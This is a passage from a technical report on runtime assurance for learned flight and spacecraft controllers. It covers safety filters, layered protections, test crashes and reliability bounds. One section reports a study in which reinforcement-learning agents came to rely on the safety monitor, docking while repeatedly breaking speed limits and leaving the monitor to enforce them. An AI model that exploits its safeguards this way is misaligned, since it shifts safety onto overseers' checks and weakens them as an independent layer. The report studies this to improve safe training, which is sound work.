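z̈ = −n²z + F_z/m

One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration. The constant n is the angle the chief travels around Earth each second. In these studies it is 0.001027 radians, which gives an orbit of about 102 minutes. The terms have these effects:

- F/m is the acceleration from the thrusters, where F is thrust and m is the deputy's mass.
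- 3n²x pushes the deputy away from the chief's height. A deputy above the chief accelerates upward, and one below accelerates downward.
- 2nẏ and −2nẋ bend the deputy's path, because the axes turn as the chief goes around Earth.
- −n²z pulls the deputy back toward the plane of the chief's orbit.

At 100 metres above the chief, the 3n²x term is only about 0.0003 m/s², less than 1/200 of the acceleration a thruster can produce, but it acts continuously. If the deputy starts there at rest relative to the chief and does not thrust, it will be 155 metres above the chief and 23 metres behind it after ten minutes, and almost 3.8 kilometres behind after a full orbit.

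Some drifting paths are safe. If the deputy starts 50 metres above the chief and moves backward at 2n × 50, or about 0.10 m/s, it will circle the chief once per orbit without using fuel, on an ellipse 100 metres high and 200 metres long. Hobbs and colleagues call such ellipses safe parking orbits, and their team has developed runtime assurance that steers the deputy into one as a backup, much as an aircraft can fall back on a loiter circle.

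### Limits on distance, speed and pointing

The exact limits vary between studies. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, controlled only the deputy's position. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, also controlled its rotation and therefore needed more limits:

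| Limit | Position only | Position and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Least distance from the chief | 10 m | 15 m |
| Greatest distance from the chief | 1,000 m | 800 m |
| Speed at distance d | 0.2 m/s + 2n·d | 0.2 m/s + 7.5n·d |
| Speed along each axis | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Drift after loss of thrust | – | No collision within 500 s |
| Angle between sensor and Sun | – | At least 40° |
| Rotation about each axis | – | 2° per second |
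| Temperature of one side | – | At most 10 °C |
| Battery energy | – | At least 1 kJ |

Like the car braking for a wall at the start of this report, the deputy must approach slowly enough to stop before it reaches the keep-out distance of 10 metres. Its approach speed must stay below √(2a(d − 10)), where d is the distance in metres between the two spacecraft and a is 0.078 m/s², slightly less than a thruster's full acceleration. At 100 metres, this rule alone would allow an approach at up to 3.7 m/s.

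The separate speed limit is much stricter because it is meant to reduce the danger from faults. With n = 0.001027 per second, the position-only limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 100, or 0.405 m/s, at 100 metres, 0.303 m/s at 50 metres, and 0.221 m/s at 10 metres. The deputy can stop from 0.405 m/s in just over a metre. The limit also allows the parking orbits described above, because a deputy on one of those ellipses never moves faster than 2n times its distance from the chief.

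A speed limit does not guarantee that the deputy will miss the chief if its thrusters fail. Suppose the deputy loses thrust 100 metres directly behind the chief while approaching at 0.405 m/s. Its forward speed carries it into a slightly higher orbit, and it passes about 24 metres from the chief. The looser limit in the rotation study allows 0.97 m/s at 100 metres. At that speed the deputy has less time to rise and passes 10.5 metres from the chief, inside the 15-metre keep-out distance. The rotation study therefore needs its drift limit as well.

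Two other limits conflict because the deputy's sensor and solar panels face the same way in the model. The sensor must stay at least 40 degrees from the Sun, but the panels produce the most power when they face it. If the panels cover 300 square centimetres, the area the team gives for one side of the deputy, they produce about 23 watts in direct sunlight. The deputy uses 15 watts, so it stops gaining charge once the panels are about 49 degrees from the Sun. It could therefore recharge only between 40 and about 49 degrees.

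### How the filter changes a thrust command

Most of the Air Force designs use a filter based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the deputy may use up its safety margin. For the speed limit, the margin h is the speed allowed at the deputy's distance minus its actual speed. The rule is dh/dt ≥ −γh, as in the X-62A's geofence example.

Suppose the deputy is 100 metres behind the chief and moving straight toward it at speed v. Moving closer lowers the speed limit by 2n·v every second, and forward acceleration a uses up more of the margin. The rule therefore becomes

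a ≤ γh − 2n·v

Suppose the neural network commands the full 1 newton toward the chief. With an illustrative γ of 0.1 per second, the filter would change the command as follows:

| Speed toward chief | Margin h | Thrust after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 m/s | 0.205 m/s | 0.24 N toward the chief |
| 0.300 m/s | 0.105 m/s | 0.12 N toward the chief |
| 0.400 m/s | 0.005 m/s | 0.003 N away from the chief |
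| 0.405 m/s | 0 | 0.010 N away from the chief |

At the speed limit, the deputy has to brake gently, using only a hundredth of its available thrust, because the permitted speed falls as it gets closer. If the network also commands a sideways push, the filter does not alter that push, because it does not immediately change the deputy's speed.

The filter can apply several limits together by searching for the nearest command that meets them all. When no such command exists, the filter in the rotation study may relax any limit except the keep-out distance, but the optimiser penalises each violation heavily. Hobbs and colleagues use a switch for limits that do not fit this method, such as a cap on total fuel use.

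### Training with runtime assurance

Runtime assurance can also intervene during training to keep the simulated spacecraft out of useless or dangerous states, but the network may learn to rely on the interventions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents in simulation to either balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

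In the docking tasks, the deputy started at rest 100 to 150 metres from the chief. It had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s, while runtime assurance enforced the 0.2 m/s + 2n·d speed limit. The team compared four designs, combining either switching or filtering with either a safe set computed in advance or a backup simulated during each run.

Switching with a safe set computed in advance worked best for training. Agents trained with filters began to dock earlier but took longer to reach high scores. Hamilton and colleagues think switching worked better because a switch does nothing until the last moment, which gives the agent more freedom to explore. The designs that simulated the backup gave less consistent results. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with one of these designs, a filter, did not improve.

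#### Whether agents come to depend on it

To check for dependence, the team tested each trained agent with runtime assurance on and then off. Some agents had lost a small amount of reward for every intervention during training, while others had paid no penalty. The results below are for switching designs and one of the study's two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation, which usually changes a network in small steps:

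| Docking task | How the safe set was checked | Penalty for interventions | Success with RTA on | Success with RTA off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | Simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D | Simulated backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D | Simulated backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D | Computed in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D | Computed in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

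Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on runtime assurance. The outcome varied even between agents whose training differed only in its random starting values. Dependence was less common when training penalized agents for interventions.

Agents can also depend on runtime assurance in ways that their success rates don't show. Turning it off hardly changed how often the agents in the fifth row of the table docked, but without it they broke a safety limit on an average of 155 of the 230 steps in a run. They had learned to dock but relied on the monitor to enforce the speed limit. The agents in the last row, which had been penalized for interventions, broke a limit on about one step in 703.

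An agent can learn this habit because it is rewarded for whatever the spacecraft does, including what the backup makes it do. If the agent commands full speed and the backup slows the spacecraft in time to dock, the agent still earns the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues tried to correct this by training agents on the backup's commands instead of their own, but in the two-dimensional task with a precomputed safe set, none of the agents trained this way with proximal policy optimisation docked successfully.

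Training without runtime assurance and penalising violations directly was the most reliable approach in the study. If the spacecraft must stay safe during training, the team recommends runtime assurance with a penalty for interventions. Either approach keeps the primary controller useful as a second layer of defence, as Brat and Pai recommend.

The Air Force team also worked with researchers at Stanford to prove properties of a two-dimensional docking network directly. They showed that a spacecraft controlled by the network, starting anywhere in a bounded region, would eventually dock and would never hit the chief too fast. Hobbs and colleagues say that such proofs are still limited to networks with few inputs and outputs, and to spacecraft with fairly simple motion.

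### Inspection with full rotation

Inspection is harder than docking because the deputy has to look at the chief from many directions. In the rotation study, Dunlap and colleagues represented the chief with 100 points on a sphere. A point counted as inspected only if it was sunlit and within the sensor's view. The network received 26 inputs and controlled the deputy's thrust and rotation.

They first tested the filter with a conventional controller designed to push the deputy toward its limits. The filter kept it within all of them for a simulated run of 2,000 seconds. They then trained one set of networks with the filter and another without it, and tested each under the conditions in which it had trained:

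| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score (target 0.95) | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Time taken | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Fuel use, as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time steps with any violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps breaking the keep-out limit | 0.14% | 0% |

The filter used about 46% more fuel but removed every violation of the keep-out, drift and Sun-pointing limits. Most remaining violations were of the speed limits along each axis, which the filter relaxed when limits conflicted. The networks never broke those speed limits without the filter, so the filter sometimes allowed violations of a less important limit to prevent violations of a more important one. Percentages of time steps understate the danger of a collision, because a single step inside the keep-out distance can end the mission.

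The team did not report how the networks trained with the filter behaved with it switched off, so this comparison does not show whether those networks had come to depend on it. The higher fuel use could come from the filter's corrections, what the networks learned in training, or both.

The network chose a new command every 10 seconds. Full thrust along one axis can change the deputy's speed by 0.83 m/s in that time, so the filter updated the command every second.

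### Computing time on space processors

Processors that can withstand radiation in space are usually older and slower than ordinary ones, and a filter that searches for the nearest safe command needs more computation than a small neural network. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, measured how long each took to run on three commercial Nvidia boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, the Unibap iX10. They estimated that inspection would need at most ten updates a second, which allows at least 100 milliseconds for each.

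The network typically took 0.8 to 1.3 milliseconds on the commercial boards and about 0.025 on the iX10. The times for the filters alone were:

| Filter design | Typical time, commercial boards | Typical time, iX10 | Longest time, iX10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set computed in advance | 3–7 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Backup simulated in flight | 6–35 ms | 0.5–6 ms | 9 ms |
| Checks the state after one time step | 14–36 ms | 4–15 ms | 60 s |

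The team ran the software in C++ on the iX10 and in Python, which is usually slower, on the commercial boards, so the iX10 was not necessarily the better processor.

The third design had to solve a harder mathematical problem, and the search sometimes reached the team's 60-second cut-off. A deputy moving at 0.4 m/s would travel 24 metres in that time.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that all the other designs can run ten times a second. Their iX10 results support this, but on the commercial boards the first design once took 148 milliseconds and the second 543, both longer than the 100 milliseconds that rate allows. The 148-millisecond delay is probably harmless at 0.4 m/s, since the deputy moves only 6 centimetres in that time. In their later overview, Hobbs and colleagues put the longest times for most designs "well below 2 milliseconds" on both types of hardware, which does not match the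 tables for the commercial boards.

The team measured speed but not protection from radiation, and it did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the type needed for long missions in harsh orbits.

### Quadrotors that imitate spacecraft

To test the controllers on real vehicles, Dunlap and colleagues flew quadrotors in a cage at an Air Force laboratory. A computer simulated the orbital physics and the deputy's path around the chief, then scaled the path down so that a quadrotor could follow it. In the first three experiments, 65 metres in space became 1 metre in the cage, and time ran ten times faster.

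The laboratory had its own runtime assurance to keep the quadrotors from hitting the walls or each other. It worked separately from the spacecraft filter the team was testing.

The team ran six experiments in which the quadrotor followed the simulated path but its actual position did not affect the controller. They then repeated three of them with the quadrotor's measured position and speed fed back to the network, the filter or both. The repeats were harder because the controllers had to handle noise and a vehicle that did not move exactly like the model.

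#### Crossing the keep-out boundary

The second experiment used a conventional primary controller that drove the deputy straight toward the chief. In the first version, the filter stopped the simulated deputy at the 10-metre boundary, but the quadrotor strayed across it. The filter had no information about the quadrotor's real position, so it could not correct the error.

When the team fed the measured position back to the filter, both the simulated deputy and the quadrotor crossed the boundary but stayed close to it instead of continuing to the chief. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using a version of the filter that allows for disturbances.

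The 10-metre boundary left no room for error. Each satellite had a radius of 5 metres in the model, so any crossing counted as a collision. However, the scaling magnified small errors, since a quadrotor one centimetre out of place represented a spacecraft 65 centimetres out of place. The experiment shows that the filter's guarantee can fail with imperfect data, but not how large the error would be in orbit.

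#### The neural network in the cage

The third experiment combined a neural network with the filter. The network had been trained without safety limits, and the filter often slowed the deputy down. The deputy flew a slightly smaller path around the chief and missed some inspection points, but its total change in speed was 10 m/s lower than without the filter. In the rotation study the filter increased fuel use, so the filter's effect on fuel appears to depend on the task and the network.

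When the network received measured positions as feedback, noise made it adjust its thrust constantly, and the vehicle's path drifted toward a wall of the cage. The laboratory's own runtime assurance intervened to prevent a crash, both with and without the spacecraft filter, which had no limit representing the wall. Dunlap and colleagues say a different scale would have kept the path farther from the wall.

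Hobbs and colleagues later wrote that the controller kept performing its task in these tests "while adhering to safety constraints". That summary omits the boundary crossings under the conventional controller.

In a laboratory test at Georgia Tech, a human used a joystick to point a platform that imitated a spacecraft. Runtime assurance kept the platform's simulated sensor, marked by a laser, from pointing into a forbidden cone of directions.

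### What has flown in orbit

Learned controllers have flown in orbit on a robot inside the International Space Station and on a small satellite, but neither test involved inspecting or docking with a satellite.

Astrobee is a robot that uses fans to move through the cabin of the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes training a neural network in a simulation without gravity, then testing it in NASA's Astrobee simulator, on hardware on the ground and aboard the station. According to a companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), the network was meant to replace Astrobee's conventional controller and directly commanded the robot's force and torque. Training rewarded the network for reaching the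 right position and orientation and penalized it for moving or turning too fast.

The team tested the network in the simulator and on the ground to check that it could move Astrobee safely before it ran on the station. These tests protected the robot by finding problems in advance, but they could not stop a bad command in flight. The penalty for excessive speed also did not set a firm speed limit. It is unclear whether a monitor could override the network aboard the station.

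The InnoCube satellite used a learned controller to turn itself and point in a fixed direction in space. *LeLaR* (2025) calls this the first successful demonstration in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which controls the direction a satellite points. The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, then compared its performance in orbit with that of InnoCube's standard conventional controller. *LeLaR* reports that the learned controller performed robustly over repeated manoeuvres.

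InnoCube's standard controller could have served as a backup, since it could point the satellite in the same conditions. It is unclear whether a monitor would have switched to it automatically. A pointing error was also less dangerous than a docking error would be. A satellite that turns the wrong way may lose power or expose a sensor to the Sun, but it can turn back if the error is detected in time.

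There appear to be no published reports of a learned controller flying a docking or inspection mission in orbit under runtime assurance.

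## Safety pilots, control rooms and flight termination

A satellite in orbit has no pilot on board to take over from a learned controller. In aircraft tests, several other layers of protection surround the onboard monitor, so that a fault in the monitor does not have to end in an accident. They act roughly in this order:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Build-up | Exposes faults in simulation before two real aircraft meet |
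| Onboard filter | Corrects a dangerous command |
| Envelope monitor | Disconnects the experimental controller when the aircraft's own motion reaches a limit |
| Safety pilot | Takes control and flies the aircraft |
| Control room | Follows the flight on telemetry and calls off the test by radio |
| Restricted airspace | Keeps other people away from an aircraft that has left its planned path |
| Flight termination system | Ends the flight, for example by cutting the engine |

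The order can change during a flight, because a pilot who sees trouble early may act before any of the software does.

### Have Leash: building up to two real aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory's hazard analysis of Have Leash covers most of these layers. In this hypothetical test, a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader.

Hobbs and colleagues propose running every scenario in simulation first. The real wingman could then fly with a simulated leader, controlled either by a computer or by a person in a ground simulator. The wingman would receive the simulated leader's position, but if the network misjudged its approach, there would be no aircraft to hit. A second real aircraft would join only after these flights.

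The team would also test the filter separately from the network. In some flights, a scripted controller would send planned commands, so the crew would know in advance when the filter should intervene. The first test objectives are keeping a safe distance, staying inside the geofence, and doing both at once. Tests of the network's own flying follow.

The plan also limits the leader to manoeuvres set in advance and makes the wingman responsible for avoiding the leader. All flights take place by day in clear weather, and the safety pilot takes over if another aircraft comes close.

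### Three layers with different duties

The three runtime assurance layers in Have Leash are the filter, the envelope monitor (the test aircraft's safety trips) and the safety pilot. They do not all protect against the same hazards:

| Hazard | Filter | Envelope monitor | Safety pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with the leader | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaving the test airspace | Yes | No | Yes |
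| Too high an angle of attack or load factor | Keeps its own commands within the limits | Yes | Flies the aircraft after a trip |
| Staying in the leader's jet wash | No | No | Yes |

The aircraft therefore has two layers of protection against a collision, not three, and only the pilot protects it from the jet wash.

A test engineer on board switches the network on for each test point and off afterwards. The safety pilot flies the aircraft between test points. People in the control room choose the next test point. They and the leader's pilot can stop the test, but the wingman's safety pilot has final authority over safety.

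### Commands that could cause an accident

Hobbs and colleagues examined the signals between these people and systems, asking what would happen if each one was wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. If any of these faults could lead to an accident, they call the signal an unsafe control action.

In one example, the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. If the filter calculated that 300 knots was safe, it would send 506, the equivalent in feet per second, and the aircraft would accelerate toward 506 knots. The aircraft could then run into the leader even though the filter's decision was correct. The envelope monitor would act only if the aircraft exceeded its airspeed limit.

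In another example, the envelope monitor disconnects the network and hands control to the pilot, but the pilot's display still shows the network in control. The pilot waits for the network to correct the aircraft, so nobody is flying it.

The crew could also switch the filter off and let the aircraft drift too close to the leader before switching the filter back on. A filter can guarantee separation only if it starts from a safe state, so Hobbs and colleagues propose that the cockpit interface check the distance and warn the crew before they switch it on.

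The analysis turns such cases into design requirements, which the team describes as work in progress. It does not estimate how likely each case is, and acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions have not yet been set.

### Leaving each layer time to act

If two layers protect against the same hazard, the first must act early enough that the second still has time to act if the first fails. Suppose the wingman is closing on the leader from directly behind at 20 m/s and must stay at least 50 metres away. It can slow down by at most 2 m/s each second, so it needs 100 metres to stop closing. These numbers are illustrative, not from the Have Leash plan.

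If the filter were the only protection, it could wait until the gap was 150 metres. But a safety pilot who was waiting to see whether it worked would then have no room left to act. Suppose the pilot needs three seconds to see that the filter has not responded and another two to take control and brake. The aircraft covers 100 metres in those five seconds, so the filter has to start at 250 metres:

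| Gap to the leader | What happens if the filter fails |
|---|---|
| 250 m | The filter should start braking but does not |
| 190 m | The pilot recognises the failure |
| 150 m | The pilot starts full braking |
| 50 m | The aircraft stops closing |

When the filter does work, it can use the extra distance to brake half as hard. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, it would have to start braking at 425 metres.

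Each added layer therefore moves the first intervention farther from the danger, which leaves less room for the manoeuvres the team wants to test. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how much margin the filter needs to keep the envelope monitor from tripping frequently.

### How one position signal can defeat several layers

The leader reports its position to the wingman by radio, and the network, the filter and the cockpit displays all use that report. The control room also receives position reports from both aircraft. If the leader's navigation unit sends a wrong position, the network steers toward the wrong point, the filter measures the distance to that point, and the control room staff see a normal approach. The envelope monitor does not react, because the wingman's angle of attack and airspeed are normal.

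A missing report can be just as dangerous. Suppose the reports stop and the wingman assumes the leader is still flying straight at 150 m/s. If the leader is actually turning at 3 degrees per second, it will be almost 100 metres to one side of its assumed position after five seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues propose that both aircraft check whether each reported value is reasonable. If a check failed, the wingman would alert the crew and follow a contingency plan, such as loitering or returning to base. This check should catch a position that suddenly jumps by a kilometre, but it could miss one that drifts by a metre every second and is 60 metres wrong after a minute.

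The safety pilot can still look out of the window, and two of the plan's rules help keep this independent source of information available. One limits flights to daytime and clear weather, which keeps the leader visible. Under the other, the wingman should stay at or below the leader's altitude when within 500 feet of it, so that the pilot does not lose sight of the leader.

Looking outside is less useful for checking whether the wingman is inside the geofence, because the boundary is invisible. If the wingman's satellite receiver gives the wrong position, the pilot has to rely on landmarks or on a control room that can track the aircraft by radar.

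### The safety pilot's limits

A safety pilot can lose sight of the leader, become distracted or lose consciousness in a hard turn, as the F-16 student did in 2016. A network could cause such a problem without breaking any limit, because a series of permitted hard turns can tire a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want pilots to end a test early if they think they may be impaired.

The pilot can also take over too soon. This is safe, but it ends the test point and may mean another flight, which brings its own risk. The plan includes a briefing before every test on the limits of the filter and envelope monitor, to help pilots judge when to wait.

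In the Have Leash design, a pilot's request to take over goes through the envelope monitor, which operates the switch between the network and the pilot. A fault in the monitor could therefore disable both the automatic protection and the pilot's ability to take over. To prevent this, the monitor must hand control to the pilot if it fails, and the pilot's commands should have two to four separate paths to the switch.

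### Airspace and flight termination

If all of these layers fail, the consequences depend on what is nearby. Private aircraft need permission to enter the restricted areas over Edwards, but they can fly through the neighbouring military operating areas without contacting the test team.

The crew of a test aircraft can eject as a last resort. An uncrewed aircraft can instead carry a flight termination system, which a range safety officer typically triggers by radio through a receiver that does not depend on the aircraft's flight computer.

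Safeguard has to send its terminate signal early enough for a falling drone to land short of the geofence. The same constraint applies to a jet, but the distances are much larger. Without drag, a jet flying level at 150 m/s at a height of 3,000 metres would fall for about 25 seconds and land 3.7 kilometres ahead. If the officer takes three seconds to decide, the jet travels another 450 metres, so the officer would have to start deciding while the jet was still more than four kilometres from the edge of the range.

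Flight termination protects people outside the cleared area but does not save the aircraft. It also offers little choice of where the aircraft lands if something goes wrong just after take-off.

### Ikhana without a chase aircraft

Large unmanned aircraft have often flown outside restricted airspace with a crewed chase aircraft, whose pilot looks out for traffic. On 12 June 2018, NASA flew Ikhana through public airspace without a chase aircraft. Marston, Valkov and Flock (2018) explain in *UAS-NAS NASA 870 Ikhana UAS No Chase COA (NCC) Flights* that the main goal was to show that detect and avoid could replace a pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft. Ikhana's primary controller was a human pilot on the ground.

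The route included Class A airspace, where controllers separate all traffic, and Class E, where small aircraft can fly by sight without talking to a controller. Without a chase pilot, the crew had to rely on Ikhana's sensors to find such aircraft.

NASA approached the flight in stages:

1. From 2014 to 2017, it flew four series of tests of detect-and-avoid systems.
2. In February and March 2018, it checked Ikhana's system in flight, first alone and then against other aircraft.
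3. In March, the Federal Aviation Administration approved flight without a chase aircraft, after a two-day safety review in February.
4. On 24 May, the team rehearsed the mission with a chase aircraft.
5. On 12 June, Ikhana flew without one.

Removing the chase aircraft made the radio equipment more important. In April, spectrum officials refused to let the team use Ikhana's control link outside restricted airspace, and approved it only after further meetings. The radio permits for the final flight list the air-to-air radar, but those for the rehearsal do not. The rehearsal may therefore not have tested the radar along the public part of the route, where it would have to help replace the chase pilot.

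A remote pilot also cannot act if the control link fails, so the team planned five lost-link routes. Marston and colleagues list a degraded control link among the project's lessons. They describe the June flight as safe and successful.

### Combat aircraft with no pilot on board

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that take directions from the pilot of a crewed fighter. A safety trip on the X-62A hands control to someone in the cockpit, but on these uncrewed jets it would have to hand control to a backup controller on board or a pilot on the ground.

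A pilot on the ground takes control later than a pilot on board. If a picture takes half a second to reach the ground and a command takes another half-second to return, the delay is one second plus the pilot's reaction time. In the dive example, the aircraft loses 51 metres of height in that one second. The ground pilot also cannot feel the aircraft's motion, and cannot intervene if the radio link is lost.

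An uncrewed aircraft has the advantage that it could turn harder to escape, up to its structural limits, whereas Have Leash had to keep its filter's manoeuvres within limits that a human body can stand.

The YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, is one of two aircraft in the program's first group. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which mission software from Collins Aerospace flew the aircraft for more than four hours. The ground crew switched on the software from a console, and an operator sent it commands. The company does not say whether any of the software was trained with machine learning, or what would have overridden it.

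### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed near the company's airport in the California desert. The company says the crash happened shortly after take-off, while The Aviationist (2026) reported that it happened during take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and Defense One (2026) reports that flights resumed on 20 May, just over six weeks after the crash.

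No published account appears to establish which safety systems acted when the YFQ-42A crashed. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the crash, a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", but he did not name them. He could have meant a flight termination system, a command from the ground or the empty land around the airport. The crash would be evidence that the last layer of safety worked if a termination system brought the jet down in a safe place, but if the jet fell there by itself, the choice of airport protected people.

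The official findings also contain little detail. The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the crash together, but the public explanation comes from the company's press release, which includes no flight data. The Air Force does not appear to have published an accident report, though one could still follow, since Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) came out almost a year after the crash it covers.

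Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, told Breaking Defense that the response supported the service's decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Test risk is easier to justify with nobody on board, provided the other layers protect people on the ground. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has since fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

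### When the trusted part is wrong

The reported fault was not in the AI pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), the aircraft's mission software, which the magazine calls the "AI pilot", chooses manoeuvres, and separate autopilot software flies them. Nothing published suggests that the autopilot was a learned controller, or says whether the mission software was running at the time.

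An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight to calculate how much lift is required. If a jet that should lift off at 75 m/s is 10% heavier than the figure in its computer, it needs about 79 m/s. The autopilot also needs the centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft balances, because this determines how strongly the aircraft resists changes in pitch. Suppose the aircraft is stable as long as its centre of gravity is no more than 10 centimetres behind the assumed position. If it is 5 centimetres behind, the tendency to return to level is half as strong as expected. If it is 15 centimetres behind and a gust raises the nose, the nose will keep rising unless the autopilot corrects it. General Atomics has not said how large the YFQ-42A's error was, or in which direction.

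Such a fault matters for runtime assurance because many designs treat the autopilot as a trusted part. ICAROUS, EVAA and Boeing's collision-avoidance system all send their escape manoeuvres through an autopilot. If a monitor replaced a dangerous command from the YFQ-42A's mission software with a safe one, the autopilot would carry out the safe command using the same wrong weight.

The monitor's prediction could also be wrong. In the dive example, suppose the 3 g pull-up takes all the lift the wings can produce. If the aircraft is 10% heavier than the monitor assumes, it pulls only about 2.7 g, loses 80 metres in the pull-up instead of 69, and ends up 11 metres below the floor.

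The term "trusted" describes a component's role in the design, and engineers still have to show that the component is reliable. When a trip disconnects an AI pilot on the X-62A, the aircraft returns to an F-16 control system that has been in use for decades. The YFQ-42A's autopilot was newly developed for that aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

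An independent check could catch some of these errors before take-off. With the same thrust, a jet that is 10% too heavy accelerates about 9% more slowly along the runway, so a monitor could compare its speed with the expected value and stop the take-off if it is too slow. Sensors measuring the load on each wheel could reveal a misplaced centre of gravity, which the speed check would miss. Both checks would have to use their own measurements, not the autopilot's figure for the weight.

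## What a record of safe flights can prove

Flight tests can expose an error like the wrong weight in the YFQ-42A's autopilot, but a series of accident-free flights does not prove that no such error remains. How much it proves depends on the number of flights, how the team chose them, and whether the monitor ever had to act.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of a failure, and the result of one flight does not affect the next. The probability that n flights all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a long run of successes unlikely, so the record rules out high values. The usual cut-off is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

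(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the formula to three X-62A counts, treating each flight, test point or intercept as an independent trial without a failure:

| Record | Trials | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI dogfighting program, 2022–2023 | 21 flights | 13% |
| Guardrails filter, 2024 | 14 test points | 19% |
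| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | 27 intercepts | 10.5% |

An AI pilot that failed on one flight in eight would still have a 6% chance of getting through 21 flights without a failure.

According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what was known before the tests.

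The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. If the small load-factor overshoots counted as a failure at just one of the 14 Guardrails test points, the bound would rise from 19% to 30%.

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per 100,000 flight hours, a team needs about 300,000 flight hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to do this. If one failure occurred, the team would need about 474,000 hours in total.

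### Why these bounds flatter the record

The formula assumes that every flight tested the same system, but the X-62A's software changed throughout the 21 flights. If a version flew three times without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate from those flights alone is 63% per flight. The earlier flights may still be relevant, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate.

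The formula also assumes that the test flights resemble the aircraft's later flights. Suppose 90% of real encounters are easy and an AI pilot fails in 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it fails in 30%. Its overall failure rate is 3.9%, but a team that tested only easy encounters would measure about 1%. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions. Many safe flights in one combination provide little evidence about the others.

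Trials on the same flight share an aircraft, a crew, the weather and often a sensor calibration. The 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts took place on eight flights. If all the intercepts on a flight tended to succeed or fail together, the record would be closer to eight trials than 27, and eight trials would give a bound of 31%. The 14 Guardrails test points took place on five flights, and five trials would give a bound of 45%.

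Finally, the count must include every attempt, and the HAVE HEAT release omits that number. If the X-62A had attempted 30 intercepts and failed in three, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 24%.

Some tests are harder than normal operations, so the record can make the system look worse than it is. The Guardrails pilot, for instance, kept trying to break the limits. A team needs data from both tests and normal operations to correct for the difference.

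### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure must therefore be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

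Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement can still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

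Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure the system had reached by then. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

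They also give a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

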